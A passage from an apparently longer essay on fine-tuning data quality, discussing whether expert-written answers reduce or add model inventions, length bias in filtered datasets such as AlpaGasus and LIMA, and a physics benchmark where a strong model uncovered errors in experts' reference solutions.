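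Experts could make this worse. A generalist's answer about kidney disease probably stays close to what is widely known, and a large model has probably learned most of that. A kidney specialist will add details that appear in few texts. The specialist's answer may be entirely true and still contain more statements that the model has no basis for. Specialists' answers should therefore reduce copied errors, but they could increase the number of confident inventions on new questions. This is an inference, and the size of the effect depends on how much of the specialist literature the model has absorbed.

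The direct test proposed earlier, with original, corrected and "I don't know" versions of contractors' answers, could settle this if it also included experts' answers. The researchers would have to keep length and style equal, or they might measure the effect of the experts' writing style.

### Choosing among answers already written

Style is a problem in research on filtering written answers. The best-known early result comes from LIMA, a 2023 project in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *REALM* (2026) cites it as evidence that a small curated set can match one orders of magnitude larger. AlpaGasus, from the same year as LIMA, used ChatGPT to grade the 52,000 machine-written answers in a data set called Alpaca. A model trained on the roughly 9,000 highest-graded answers did better than one trained on all of them.

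Both filters may have worked for some reason other than removing errors. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) kept only the 1,000 longest answers, a filter that can't detect errors. In one comparison judged by GPT-4, the model trained on those answers beat the model trained on the full data set 151 times, tied 36 times and lost 65 times.

The researchers then read 50 pairs of responses themselves. In 33 of them, both responses followed the instruction about equally well, and GPT-4 preferred one because it was more detailed. The researchers agreed that the detail made those responses more helpful. When GPT-4 was told not to favour length, its verdicts agreed with its earlier ones 94% of the time.

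So a filter can improve a model's ratings by selecting for a style of answering, without selecting for truth. The extra detail may be useful when the task is to plan a trip or write a letter. But when the model can't answer a factual question, a habit of giving more detail creates more chances to make something up.

Filters for truth need some evidence about each answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter doesn't transfer directly to people because it reads the teacher's internal state. To filter answers written by contractors, a developer would have to check claims against sources, compare them with other models' answers, or ask experts.

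### Errors in the experts' own solutions

Experts make mistakes too, and a strong model can now find some of them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from 32 physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. The researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right.

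Astra's score looked lower at first because its answers to several more problems differed from the contributors'. When the researchers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case.

If a developer had used the original solutions for fine-tuning, the model would have been trained on a leading specialist's mistakes, in the specialist's own field, on problems it could already answer correctly. Expert gating would not have excluded any of them. If the developer had used the solutions to score attempts in reinforcement learning, Astra would have lost reward for correct answers.

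The researchers don't count these errors, so the study doesn't show how often experts make them. A disagreement with Astra prompted the closer look, so a mistake that both the physicist and the model made could have gone unnoticed. Some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

Comparing the two answers is still an easy way to find doubtful demonstrations. A developer can have a strong model answer each question before seeing the expert's solution, and send only the disagreements back for review. This is safer than trusting either side by default. The weaker models in the study often disagreed with the experts because the models were wrong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. A rule favouring these models' answers would have removed many good solutions.

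Astra failed only one problem when it had full access to the web. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the person who set it had started from the equation. Chandra and colleagues describe this as an information asymmetry between the agent and the problem's creator, and add that the solution plays on the terms of the question. An expert's worked solution to such a problem might be correct but mostly teach a model to write down an equation it had no way of finding.

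Physicists can check calculations like these by attempting them a second time. They also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and when to replace one that is too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues' impression from experience is that current agents do this less well than people, but they did not measure it. To train this judgement, a developer would still need experts to demonstrate it, and would find it much harder than with calculations to tell when the experts were wrong.
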